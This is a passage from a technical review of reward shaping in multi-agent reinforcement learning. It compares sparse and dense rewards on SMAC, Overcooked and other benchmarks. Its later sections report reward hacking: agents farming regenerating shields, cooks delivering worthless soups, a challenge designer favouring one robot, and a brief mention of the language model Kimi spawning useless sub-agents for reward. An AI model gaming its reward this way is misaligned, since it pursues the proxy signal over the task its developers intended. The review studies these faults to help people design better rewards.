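In Simple Spread, the distance term makes up nearly all of the reward. It measures the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, so it doesn't specify which agent should go to which landmark, unlike the potential that Xiao and colleagues built from assigned landmarks. *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2025) uses a sparse version of this kind of task, in which the team earns 1 when an agent occupies a landmark.

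VMAS also mostly rewards progress. In Transport, the team's reward is the reduction in the package's distance from the goal, with no separate reward for arriving. To study exploration in *Wonder Wins Ways*, Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) had to convert seven of their nine VMAS tasks to sparse rewards.

In Football, researchers explicitly choose whether to train on goals alone or add the checkpoint rewards. The ten checkpoints are worth 1 in total, as much as a goal. A team that scores before reaching all of them also receives the rewards for those it skipped. Jo and colleagues added their own rule, which ended the episode with a negative reward if the ball went back to the other half. Their table of rewards does not include this rule. It teaches the team to keep attacking, which the goal and checkpoint rewards do not do directly.

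Researchers also build paired versions of a task to compare sparse and dense rewards. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses grid tasks in which two agents must cooperate, for example by holding a door open so that both can reach the next room. In the sparse version, the team earns a reward only when both are through. The dense version adds a reward of 0.1 the first time an agent enters each of the circular areas around the door and the switches.

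Researchers who report using no reward shaping may mean only that they added none to the environment's built-in rewards. Agents trained on default SMAC still learn from rewards for damage, and those trained on Simple Spread learn from rewards based on distance. The delayed battle rewards in Kapoor and colleagues' tests also included damage.

### What "sparse SMAC" means

Researchers who want a harder test often use "sparse SMAC", but the name refers to at least two different rewards. Some papers remove the reward for damage but keep those for kills, deaths and victory. Others give a single reward at the end of the battle.

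| Paper and its name for the setting | Damage | Enemy killed | Own unit lost | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues, Han and colleagues: "dense" | hit points of both sides | 10 | −5 | 200 | 0 |
| *Cooperative Exploration*: "dense" | 1 when dealt, −1 when taken | none listed | none listed | 200 | none listed |
| Jo and colleagues, Han and colleagues: "sparse" | 0 | 10 | −5 | 200 | 0 |
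| Han and colleagues: "super sparse" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| *Cooperative Exploration*: "sparse" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, use the last of these rewards and call it "fully sparse" to distinguish it from the "dense or semi-sparse" versions in earlier work. Their term is clearer, because the reward that Jo and colleagues call sparse is still given for events throughout the battle.

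Papers also describe the dense reward differently. *Shapley Machine* lists no penalty for losing units, while Jo and colleagues and Han and colleagues list −5. The difference is probably due to a setting in SMAC's code, on by default, that leaves out all the negative terms. When it is on, the −5 penalty has no effect on training, even if a paper lists it.

Suppose five marines fight six. The same three battles would earn these totals under the different definitions of "sparse":

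| Outcome | Kills, deaths and victory | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 1 for a win only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win with two marines left | 60 − 15 + 200 = 245 | 1 | 1 |
| Lose all five after killing five | 50 − 25 = 25 | −1 | 0 |
| Avoid the enemy until time runs out | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The returns are on different scales, so their averages cannot be compared. Dividing by the maximum does not fix this, because the first reward distinguishes the team that nearly won from the team that ran away and the other two don't. Under the first reward, a learner that has never won can still improve by killing more enemies. This reward also gives the learner the designer's rule of thumb that trading one marine for one enemy is worth 5, even though a team that starts with fewer marines will lose if it keeps trading one for one.

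A win means the same thing in every paper, but win rates compare teams that trained on different information. An algorithm that wins 80% of its games after training on kills and deaths can use frequent feedback, while one that wins as often after training on a single final reward has found a winning strategy almost without guidance. Han and colleagues note that two methods with good published results on partly sparse rewards, one of them FoX, struggled when the only reward came at the end.

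The two forms of final reward are closer to each other, but they are not equivalent either. A team that receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise gets no information from the reward until its first win. If a loss gives −1, the team can learn to survive longer before it has ever won, because later defeats are discounted more. With γ = 0.99, a defeat after 20 steps counts as −0.82 at the start of the episode, and one after 70 steps counts as −0.49. The team can also learn to run away until time is up. SMAC's sparse-reward option gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Cooperative Exploration* refers to that option but mentions only the reward for winning, so its teams may have trained on the same reward as Han and colleagues' teams.

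Other settings also have to match before two scores can be compared. *Cooperative Exploration* gives the exact version of StarCraft II it used and warns that the game's dynamics differ between versions. Han and colleagues report setting the computer opponent's strength to level 7, as in several earlier papers.

### How well each environment tests shaping

An experiment on shaping needs a measure of success that the shaping cannot raise directly. An experiment that tests whether a reward works in new situations also needs a sufficiently varied environment.

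| Environment | Measure of success | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | win rate | choice of fixed map |
| SMACv2 | win rate | unit types and starting positions in each episode, team size |
| SMAX | win rate | the same, and a choice of fixed battles |
| Overcooked | dishes delivered | kitchen layout |
| Level-Based Foraging | share of the food collected | grid size, number and levels of agents and items |
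| Robotic warehouse | deliveries | warehouse size, number of robots and requests |
| Google Research Football | goals or matches won | drill, number of players |
| Simple Spread | landmarks covered, which the researcher must count | number of agents and landmarks |
| VMAS | depends on the task | task, number of robots |
| POGEMA | share of agents that reach their goals | map, number of obstacles and agents |

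Simple Spread is the weakest on the first point. If each of three landmarks is 0.5 from its nearest agent, the team loses 1.5 per step and covers no landmarks. A team that covers two landmarks exactly, with the third 1.5 from its nearest agent, also loses 1.5 per step. Both teams get the same return, so a study that adds more distance shaping has no independent score unless it counts covered landmarks.

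The dense grid tasks in *Cooperative Exploration* have a similar problem. In the dense version of the door task, plain Q-learning had an average episode reward of 1.25, but that figure combines rewards for checkpoints and for success, so it doesn't show how often both agents got through. Pan and colleagues also score VMAS by average episode reward, and a result such as 172 on one task doesn't clearly indicate how many robots finished the job. In SMAX and Overcooked, by contrast, Urgun could train on one reward and measure performance on the task reward alone, which in SMAX averages out to the win rate.

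Environments also differ in whether they can test credit allocation. SMAC gives one reward to the whole team, so a researcher who wants to give a damage bonus to the unit that fired has to write that reward separately. Overcooked already gives its shaping reward to the cook who acts, so moving the same 3 points to the other cook, or splitting them, is a small change that leaves the recipe, layout and task reward as they are. Level-Based Foraging divides each item's value among the agents that loaded it in proportion to their levels. If the only item on the grid has level 3 and agents of levels 1 and 2 load it together, they receive 1/3 and 2/3. The warehouse and POGEMA reward agents individually too. The researcher also has to check that the training library keeps these rewards separate.

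Another advantage of Level-Based Foraging, the warehouse and POGEMA is that they have no native shaping by default, so a designer who adds a reward can attribute any change in learning to it. In SMAC or Overcooked, a study has to specify whether the new reward replaces the native shaping or is added to it. The warehouse has an optional setting that gives half the reward for delivering a shelf and half for putting it back, so warehouse studies should also state which setting they use. POGEMA is less suited to studying close teamwork because, in its basic version, agents need to stay out of each other's way but never have to act together.

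The original SMAC has little variety within a map, which limits its use for testing transfer. Its fixed starting positions let agents rely on memorised sequences, and on some maps a team that observes only the time step can still win battles. SMACv2 was a response to this weakness, but exploration research has been slow to adopt it. Han and colleagues, for example, chose SMAC over SMACv2 to follow an earlier study. In *Shapley Machine*, Wang and colleagues add variety by changing the teammates, mixing the agents they are training with a varying number of agents pre-trained by five other algorithms.

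Changes of layout in Overcooked matter more for shaping, because a new layout can change which actions deserve a reward. Research on reward design in 2026 also used Overcooked regularly, including MARS-RA, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* and GARDEN. Urgun developed one reward on three kitchens and then used it to train new teams in two others, one of them Forced Coordination. In SMAX, Urgun used three battles for development and two for testing. The test battles were mostly larger versions of the earlier ones, with ten marines against eleven instead of five against six, and ten randomly chosen units a side instead of five. They therefore test whether a reward suits bigger teams more than whether it suits a different kind of fight. Two test scenarios per environment is also a small number, and the usual Overcooked kitchens have only two cooks.

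Some of these environments leave little room for improvement. In 2021, *Cooperative Exploration* reported that QMIX won about 97% of battles on two easy SMAC maps with dense rewards, but none with only a single reward at the end of each battle. Such maps can show that shaping matters, but final win rates on them can't distinguish between two good shaped rewards. Win rates on harder maps have also risen, even without dense rewards. No method in the 2021 study won on 3s_vs_5z with only a final reward. Qu and colleagues, whose method uses a language model to identify important intermediate states, reached 83% on that map and 98% on a map with nine units a side.

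SMACv2 leaves more room for improvement. In Pan and colleagues' sparse versions of two five-a-side battles, the best methods won 74% and 48% of the time. In Urgun's experiments, the average win rate on the two SMAX test battles was 51.0% with the default reward and 89.9% with the best generated reward. In Level-Based Foraging, several algorithms in Papoudakis and colleagues' tests collected all the food on a small grid. Researchers can make the foraging, warehouse and path-finding tasks harder by changing the map or the number of agents, which is more difficult with SMAC's fixed battles.

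## Experiments comparing shaped with sparse rewards

Researchers often report that a team of agents learned with a shaped reward and failed with a sparse one. How much we can conclude about shaping from this result depends on what else differed between the two teams.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The teams trained with shaped and sparse rewards need the same task, learning algorithm, number of training steps and number of seeds, and the researcher has to score them on the task return alone. Bahrpeyma sees the main danger of adjusting rewards during training in cooperative systems as being that it can change the game while appearing to speed up learning. A score that includes the shaping rewards hides this, because it rises whenever the agents collect more of them.

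The number of training steps matters because shaping can affect how fast a team learns, how well it performs in the end, or both. Suppose shaped teams win 80% of battles after one million steps and never improve, while unshaped teams win none for three million steps and then climb to 95%. Shaping would look better in an experiment that stopped after two million steps, and the sparse reward would look better in one that ran for ten million. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), plain PPO without shaping could not learn Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen within one million steps. This result is about learning speed in a short training run; the Overcooked agents in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) trained for 60 million steps.

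The budget should also include the steps a method uses to explore or learn its reward, and the shaped and sparse conditions should get the same amount of tuning. Several seeds are necessary because a team with a sparse reward may or may not find its first success by chance in time, so two runs of the same program can end very differently.

Most of the studies below introduce a new learning method and mainly compare learners under one sparse reward. If they include a dense reward, they use it as a reference.

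### The same learners with dense and sparse rewards

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one of the closest comparisons, tested five learners on three SMAC maps, both with dense rewards and with a single reward at the end of the battle. The table gives the percentage of battles won over the last 100 test episodes, averaged over five seeds. The "bonus" is a small extra reward for reaching rarely visited states, and CMAE is the paper's own method.

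| Learner | 3m, sparse / dense | 2m_vs_1z, sparse / dense | 3s_vs_5z, sparse / dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.0 / 97.9 | 0.0 / 97.1 | 0.0 / 75.0 |
| QMIX with bonus | 11.7 / 97.3 | 19.8 / 95.8 | 0.0 / 78.1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 2.7 / 98.3 | 0.0 / 98.5 | 0.0 / 92.2 |
| Weighted QMIX with bonus | 11.5 / 98.9 | 19.4 / 96.0 | 0.0 / 95.3 |
| CMAE | 47.7 / 98.7 | 44.3 / 98.2 | 0.0 / 81.3 |

The choice of reward affected results more than the choice of learner. On the 3m map, the best and worst learners were 48 points apart with the sparse reward and less than 2 points apart with the dense one. CMAE's sparse-reward result there had a standard deviation of 35 points, so its five runs must have differed widely.

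On 3s_vs_5z, three ranged units face five melee fighters and can win only by scattering the enemies and killing them one at a time. Later methods have won on this map with only a reward at the end of the game, so the zero win rates reflect the limits of the 2021 algorithms and the amount of training they received.

Experiments in Overcooked show a similar gap. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which teams learn a series of tasks, the same learner scored 0.90 with the default shaping and 0.19 with rewards for deliveries alone. In *CooT* (2025), two methods that train agents with varied partners also did much worse without shaping in most kitchens.

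### Searching for the first win

A team that has never won learns little from a reward for winning. Exploration bonuses give it something else to pursue. A common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, which gives 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The designer doesn't have to know which states are good, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. If two agents push a box on a 15 by 15 grid, there are about 11 million ways to place the agents and the box, even though the reward depends only on which of the 225 positions the box is in.

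CMAE counts visits over small groups of state variables. It picks a rarely seen combination, such as an unusual position of the box, and rewards all the agents for reaching it together. In the sparse versions of three grid tasks, agents trained with CMAE succeeded every time within three million steps, while Q-learning never did, with or without a bonus. Exploring the full state instead cut CMAE's win rate on 3m from 47.7% to 9.4%. In the dense version of the box task, where the reward already guided the agents, CMAE scored no better than plain Q-learning.

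Han and colleagues narrow the search differently. Their method, ISA, measures how much information each of an agent's actions gives about the change in each state variable. Each agent then explores only the variables it can influence. Once the team finds a winning state, ISA rewards each agent for bringing its own variables closer to their values in that state. The reward for each step is the distance before the step minus the distance after it. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the knowledge comes from the team's first win.

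On SMAC, Han and colleagues rewarded agents only for the outcome of each battle and counted all of ISA's preliminary steps toward its step budget. IPPO, QMIX and COMA learned almost nothing. On a map with two ranged units against one stationary enemy, ISA did 56% better than the strongest competitor after 1.6 million steps.

MASER and FoX both struggled here, despite good results with partly sparse rewards. MASER chooses intermediate goals partly by their estimated value, and these estimates probably contain little information before the first win. Good results with partly sparse rewards are therefore weak evidence that a method can learn when only the outcome is rewarded.

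Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents also have to direct their influence at the same thing for long enough. Their method, FIM, adds this reward to the task reward:

r = Σ w_d · Inf_d · max(e_d, 1), summed over the state variables d.

- Inf_d is how much more the variable changes under the agents' joint action than it would if one agent acted at random, added up over the agents.
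- e_d is a running total of past influence on the variable, which fades over time.
- w_d is higher for variables that have changed in the least varied ways so far.

In a test task with two boxes, a box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two cells when both do. The team succeeds only if both agents push the same box to a wall before time runs out. FIM was the only method that solved the task. LAIES, which relies on a person to name the important variables, failed even when given the right ones, because the agents also needed a reason to stay with one box.

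Park and colleagues then tested FIM on five difficult SMAC maps, three SMACv2 battles and eight football drills, with five seeds each and rewards only for the final result. FIM had the highest success rates of the methods trained on these sparse rewards. On 3s_vs_5z, the variables with the highest weights included the enemies' health, which changes a lot only when several agents attack the same enemy. SMAC's designers also chose to reward reductions in enemy health, so FIM had recovered part of their knowledge from the agents' experience.

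On SMAC, Park and colleagues also show QMIX with dense rewards and call it an upper bound. FIM builds on QMIX, so the two methods differ mainly in their extra rewards, and this is the study's most informative comparison for a designer. But calling it an upper bound is an assumption, because rewards for damage and kills are not guaranteed to produce the highest possible win rate. The comparison with the other sparse-reward methods is less even, because FIM used the best settings from its own ablation tests while the others used their published settings.

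FIM's reward has no invariance guarantee either. When Park and colleagues gave it too much weight, the agents prioritized it over winning and training became unstable.

Agents can also share information about what is new to them. On three sparse SMAC maps, the shared bonus in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) led to faster learning or a higher win rate than three simpler bonuses, over eight seeds. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) trains agents without bonuses to reach a specified goal, with a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. According to the paper, this requires no knowledge beyond the task itself, but the agents need a description of success that they can recognise in their observations, whereas ISA has to discover a winning state.

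### Expert rules under both kinds of reward

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, encode a designer's knowledge as rules, whereas exploration methods try to do without it. They test their method, LIGHT, with both dense and sparse rewards. Under one rule for 3m, a marine should prefer to move if its health is below 15 or it has no enemy to attack. LIGHT turns the rules into a preferred probability for each action. On each step, an agent receives a penalty equal to the distance between its own preferences and those of the rules.

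With dense rewards, most of the algorithms won nearly 100% of battles on 3m and two similar maps, so these tests could not show whether the rules improved final performance. With sparse rewards, LIGHT did better than all its competitors on every map. The sparse rewards still included points for kills and losses, so the study doesn't show whether the rules would help a team rewarded only for the outcome of the battle.

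VDN, which had no rules, reached a higher return early in training in Level-Based Foraging, but LIGHT overtook it and finished with a higher return.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the rules with random preferences and kept the rest of the method the same. Performance fell on both maps they tried. Few studies of shaping include this control, which separates the effect of the knowledge from the effect of having an extra reward on every step.

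Two features of LIGHT make the results harder to interpret. A program used decision trees to extract the rules from recorded games, so LIGHT drew on experience that is not counted in its training budget. The penalty can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so the team loses less reward in a shorter battle. On the map with four marines a side, LIGHT took 21.6 steps on average to win, compared with 25.1 for QMIX. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better policies, but some of the difference may come from the pressure to finish quickly.

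### A dense reward learned by ranking

A program can also derive a dense reward from the sparse one. ARMS, by Abboud and Gal, alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents train on the current learned reward. In the second, the program draws 8,192 pairs of recorded 16-step segments and checks which segment of each pair earned more of the original reward. It then adjusts the learned reward so that the better segment gets a higher total, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that MARS-RA applies to camera images. A single network, shared by all agents, takes in one agent's observation and outputs a reward for each of that agent's five possible actions.

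The learned reward replaces the original one, so the theorem about potential-based shaping does not apply. Abboud and Gal prove a different result for settings where every action has a deterministic outcome. If the other agents' policies are fixed and the new reward ranks all of agent *i*'s possible trajectories in the same order as the original, agent *i*'s best responses stay the same. If this holds for every agent, whatever the others' policies, the game keeps its Nash equilibria.

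The proof requires outcomes to be certain because, when they aren't, changing the rewards can change the best choice even if their order stays the same. Suppose a robot can take a route that always earns 4, or one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on what its partner does. The second route is better, at 5 on average. If the rewards 0, 4 and 10 become 0, 8 and 10, the first route becomes better, because it earns 8 while the second still averages 5. Such cases can arise with PPO, since the agents it trains act partly at random. The ranking is also only approximate in practice, since the network learns from short segments and receives only one agent's view.

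Abboud and Gal tested ARMS in POGEMA, on a 20 by 20 map with obstacles on 30% of the cells. Whenever an agent reaches its goal, it gets a new one. A planner gives each agent a route, and the agent receives a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it reaches. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal delivered the accumulated amount only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. With a delay of 1 step, the reward stays dense. They compared ARMS with the unshaped reward and with a potential based on the Manhattan distance to the goal, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps the agent would need if there were no obstacles.

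The table shows the total waypoint reward that teams using IPPO had collected by the end of training, averaged over ten seeds.

| Agents | Delay in steps | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS had no advantage at a delay of 1. With MAPPO, its lead was clearest for 16 and 32 agents. The gains at long delays are surprising because many of the segments contain no reward. If segments start at random times, about 20% of them contain no reward at a delay of 20, and about 47% at a delay of 30.

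The hand-made potential was not a strong baseline. On a map full of obstacles, the Manhattan distance often rewards an agent for walking into a dead end, although the planner already had a real route. A potential based on the remaining length of that route would have encoded much better knowledge. The results therefore show that ARMS beat a common choice of potential, but not that it would beat one made by a well-informed designer.

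The main problem is the measure, because agents can collect waypoint rewards by stepping back and forth, which earns 0.01 on every second step. Abboud and Gal found that agents did this when exploration was low. Agents blocked each other early in training, so the recorded segments covered few kinds of behaviour. The reward network learned from these segments and reinforced the same behaviour, which then filled the next batch of recordings.

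They detected the problem by measuring throughput, the number of goals the whole team reaches per step. At the low exploration setting, which also produced the scores in the table, sixteen agents with IPPO and ARMS had a throughput of 0.002, or about half a goal per 256-step episode. Raising the weight on exploration from 0.023 to 0.35 increased it to 0.031, or about eight goals per episode. With 32 agents, throughput rose from 0.010 to 0.118, or about one goal per agent per episode. Eight agents with MAPPO barely improved.

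Abboud and Gal report throughput only for ARMS, so it can be compared with the other two rewards only on waypoints and collisions. On 50 new maps, 32 agents trained with more exploration had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. Fewer collisions suggest better coordination, but agents that move back and forth in an empty corner also avoid collisions. There is good evidence that ARMS speeds up the collection of waypoint rewards, but it is still unclear whether its teams reach more goals than the others.

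### A separate learned reward for each agent

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each agent its own shaping network, which saw only that agent's observations and actions. The agents shared no information during training. Akella compared this system, DMARL-RSA, with IPPO and MAPPO in Simple Spread, using three agents, 5,000 training episodes and three seeds.

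| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Scores with the learned shaping did not differ significantly from IPPO's, and both methods scored far below MAPPO. Akella blames non-stationarity, credit assignment and a possible conflict between individual rewards and the team's objective.

MAPPO had the highest reward but covered the fewest landmarks. Akella suggests that its agents learned to take complementary positions that keep the total distance low, while the other algorithms' agents each rushed to the nearest landmark. The bonuses that Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks may also explain the result. Simple Spread's own reward consists only of penalties and can never be above zero, so MAPPO's average of 1.92 must include some of these bonuses.

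According to the paper's text, all three methods received these bonuses, but the table of settings lists them only for MAPPO and IPPO. The table also lists a higher learning rate for MAPPO, although the rates were equal according to the text. The 26-point gap may therefore reflect differences in rewards or tuning as well as the lack of shared information.

Even a clean result would not establish the "fundamental limitations" in the title. Akella acknowledges that the study covers one environment, three agents and one shaping network design. The theoretical argument shows that individual rewards can lead agents away from the team's best outcome, but not that they must. For example, separate potentials added to a shared task reward create no such conflict. ARMS considerably raised the waypoint rewards of independent learners, and it too calculates rewards from one agent's observations, though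 its agents share one reward network. Akella's experiment does show that adding a learned reward to each agent is not enough to improve independent learning in this task.

### When sparse rewards do as well

Shaping helps little when a team reaches the task reward often enough by chance. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, VDN learns quickly at first because agents wandering around a small grid sometimes load food together. Training against opponents can also reduce the need for shaping. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones that trained against each other on a sparse reward for competing won an average of 91% of simulated races against drones trained in other ways. Adding a reward for competing to a dense reward often made drones lose more races, and those drones still failed on tracks with obstacles.

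The sparse reward's advantage depended on the competition. Among drones that trained alone, the sparse reward did not often beat the dense one. On one track, the best drones' win rate also dropped to between 62% and 66% against two of the alternatives. A race between two learners usually has a winner even if both fly badly, so the reward arrives from the start. The two warehouse robots don't race each other, so they lack this source of early reward. A later section describes a comparison between shaped and win-or-loss rewards in the video game Dota 2, where teams both cooperate and compete.

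### Easier tasks and fading rewards

A curriculum makes early success more likely by changing the task instead of the reward. The warehouse robots could start next to the load and, as they improve, begin each episode further away. They would earn reward only for lifting it. *CCL* (2025) proposes a method that evolves the training tasks along with the agents, on the grounds that dense rewards rely on prior knowledge that often misses part of how agents interact. A curriculum still needs a way to judge which tasks are easier. If a person judges this, they use their domain knowledge to choose the tasks instead of to design the reward.

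Another option is to keep the shaping but reduce it during training. The Overcooked agents in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* train on

r_train = r_sparse + α(t) · r_shaped, with α(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H),

where t is the number of steps so far and H is the step at which the shaping disappears. The purpose is to learn quickly at first and optimise only deliveries at the end. In that study, H equals the full 60 million steps of training. The bonuses for handling ingredients still have half their value after 30 million steps and a tenth after 54 million, so the agents spend almost no time on deliveries alone. A smaller H would leave more time to correct habits that earned bonuses without producing soup, but the guidance might end before a slow team has learned to deliver.

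Fading out the bonuses returns the training reward to the task reward, but it does not undo what the team learned from the early bonuses. If the bonuses led the warehouse robots in the earlier example to settle on the less valuable near load, the robots may keep choosing it after the bonuses are gone.

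## How teams exploit shaped rewards

A team that trains on bonuses may learn to collect the bonuses instead of doing its job. In this kind of reward hacking, the shaped return typically climbs during training while the task return stays flat or falls. If the team is failing to learn, both returns stay low.

The circling cyclist mentioned earlier is a well-known single-agent case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) did not penalise riding away from the goal, so riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres earned a high reward. Suppose every move incurs a penalty of 1 and every move towards the goal also earns a reward of 3. Going forward and back then gains 1, so a hundred such trips earn as much as a reward of 100 at the goal.

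Teams can exploit most added rewards. If agents can choose any policy, including stochastic ones, and the shaped return and the task return rank policies differently, then some change of policy raises the shaped return and lowers the task return, unless one of the returns is the same for every policy. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it doesn't change how policies are ranked. Whether a team finds a harmful change depends on how easy that change is to learn.

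### Three faults in team rewards

A designer of team rewards can reward an event that doesn't help the task, reward an event each time it happens even though the agents can undo and repeat it, or reward the wrong agent.

Overcooked's native shaping can reward a worthless event, because it gives a cook 5 for picking up a cooked soup even if no customer ordered it. The designers presumably expected cooks to pick up only soups worth delivering. Devlin and Kudenko deliberately introduced the same fault with their bonus of 30 for a mismatch. A later section describes how the language model Kimi could earn reward by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful.

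A team can collect a shaped reward repeatedly only if the rewarded event can happen again. In the first section's example, a warehouse robot left the load and returned to it, and Abboud and Gal's path-finding agents stepped back and forth between waypoints. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes a less obvious case from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped to create the StarCraft benchmark SMAC. SMAC rewarded teams for damaging an enemy's health or shields, but the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. Samvelyan's teams learned to hold off from killing Protoss enemies, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again. If an enemy has 50 shield points and each is worth 1, draining its shields four times earns 200, the same as the reward for winning, and the team can still win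 afterwards.

The reward for damage would have been much safer if the enemies' shields had not regenerated. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about a racing game in which a boat circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. If the targets had been laid out slightly differently, or there had been no lagoon, the same reward might have produced a boat that raced normally. A designer therefore has to check a reward against the rules of the environment, including whether anything regrows, reappears or resets.

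A shaped reward can go to the wrong agent only in a team. In Overcooked, adding an onion to a pot is a useful step to reward, since every soup needs onions. But in the Forced Coordination layout, the built-in shaping rewards the cook who puts the onion in the pot and not the partner who passed it over the counter.

Agents can also exploit a reward that gives some of them a shared interest. In PAIRED, a training method from Dennis and colleagues, one agent designs challenges for two others and earns the difference between their scores. This reward is meant to encourage challenges that are hard but possible. Dharna and colleagues report that in a robotics version, the designer appeared to push harder against one robot and make the task easier for the other. Both the designer and the favoured robot gained from a larger difference in scores. The researchers did not establish how the designer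 told the two robots apart.

To find out how much damage a fault does, and whether correcting it helps, researchers have to train comparable teams with and without it.

### Worthless soups in Overcooked

Urgun and Gungor made such comparisons in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, first released in March 2026 and later revised. They used version 1.1.0 of the Overcooked simulator, which lets cooks start cooking before the recipe is complete. In their kitchens, only a soup with three onions earned the task reward of 20. All teams trained with a version of MAPPO that kept each cook's rewards separate, and each cook received half of the task reward.

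With the native shaping, the two cooks in Forced Coordination learned to deliver soups that were all invalid. They delivered 407 in 150 evaluation episodes, and 386 of those contained a single onion. Counting deliveries without checking whether the soups were valid would have made the team look fairly productive.

A soup with one onion can earn the pair 3 for the onion, 3 for the dish and 5 for picking up the soup, or 11 in total. A proper three-onion soup earns 17 in shaping and 20 for the delivery, or 37. Three single-onion soups use the same number of onions but can earn only 33, so a pair that already knows how to make proper soup does better under the native shaping by making it. But single-onion soup is much easier to discover, since it takes two passes over the counter (an onion and a dish) instead of four, and the cooks never progressed to proper soup.

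### Testing a reward before training on it

Urgun and Gungor built a diagnostic that measures what a reward encourages without training a team. For Overcooked, it works as follows:

1. It takes a recorded state in which a cook could do something relevant to the recipe, such as picking up a soup.
2. It replays one step from that state twice in the unmodified simulator. In one replay the cook acts and the partner stays still, and in the other both stay still.
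3. It subtracts the cook's reward for staying still from its reward for acting. This difference is the gap.
4. It compares the sign of the gap with a label fixed in advance. Starting or collecting a correct soup should have a positive gap. Starting an incomplete soup or collecting a worthless one should have a negative gap.

Under the native shaping, the gap for collecting a worthless soup was +5, and this fault led to the 407 soups. The gap for starting an incomplete recipe was 0, so the reward gave the cook no incentive to wait for more onions.

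Level-Based Foraging needed a different measurement. In this version, two agents had to load each of three food items together on a 10 by 10 grid. If one item is 2 cells from the left agent and 8 from the right agent, and another is 5 cells from both, the pair can meet soonest at the second item, after 5 steps. If the left agent then steps towards the first item, it gets closer to its own nearest food, but the soonest possible meeting is now 6 steps away. The diagnostic averages the reward over recorded steps of this kind. A hand-written reward based on each agent's nearest food gave an average of +0.056.

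A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then revised the rewards. It used the diagnostic's results and the training records to identify a mismatch, and rewrote the reward terms responsible. It could test a revision in short training runs before a full run. Each of the two rounds had two candidates, and the one with the highest task return became the starting point for the next round. The table shows the steps in Forced Coordination, each trained with one seed.

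| Reward | Gap for starting an invalid soup | Gap for collecting a worthless soup | Task return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalties for both events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: shared credit for placing onions | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: collecting gap made negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
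| Round 2: the same, and credit for the supplier | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

The penalties removed the exploit, but the team made no soup. Although both gaps had the right sign, the cook with the onions still had little reason to pass them. The large improvement came when the language model gave both cooks credit for useful placements and added a small penalty for holding a dish too early. Correcting the last wrong sign, from +0.01 to −0.01, raised the return by only 0.6. Urgun and Gungor selected the final version, which also rewarded the supplier when the partner collected a valid soup, because it had the highest return.

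### Results in three tasks

They then trained new teams on new seeds with the selected reward and with four alternatives. The first was a manual reward, which in the kitchens had the same terms as the native shaping but split them equally between the cooks. For the second, the language model wrote rewards from training statistics alone, following a method called Eureka that the next section covers. For the third, the language model had the same tools as in the main method but not the diagnostic. The fourth was the task reward alone. Asymmetric Advantages is a kitchen in which each cook can make soup alone, but the two do better by specialising.

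| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Manual shaping | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model without diagnostic | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with diagnostic | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

These are task returns, averaged over five seeds. In the kitchens, each proper soup earns 20 points, so agents trained with the best reward in Forced Coordination made about 4.4 soups per episode. In Foraging, a return of 1 means the agents collected everything.

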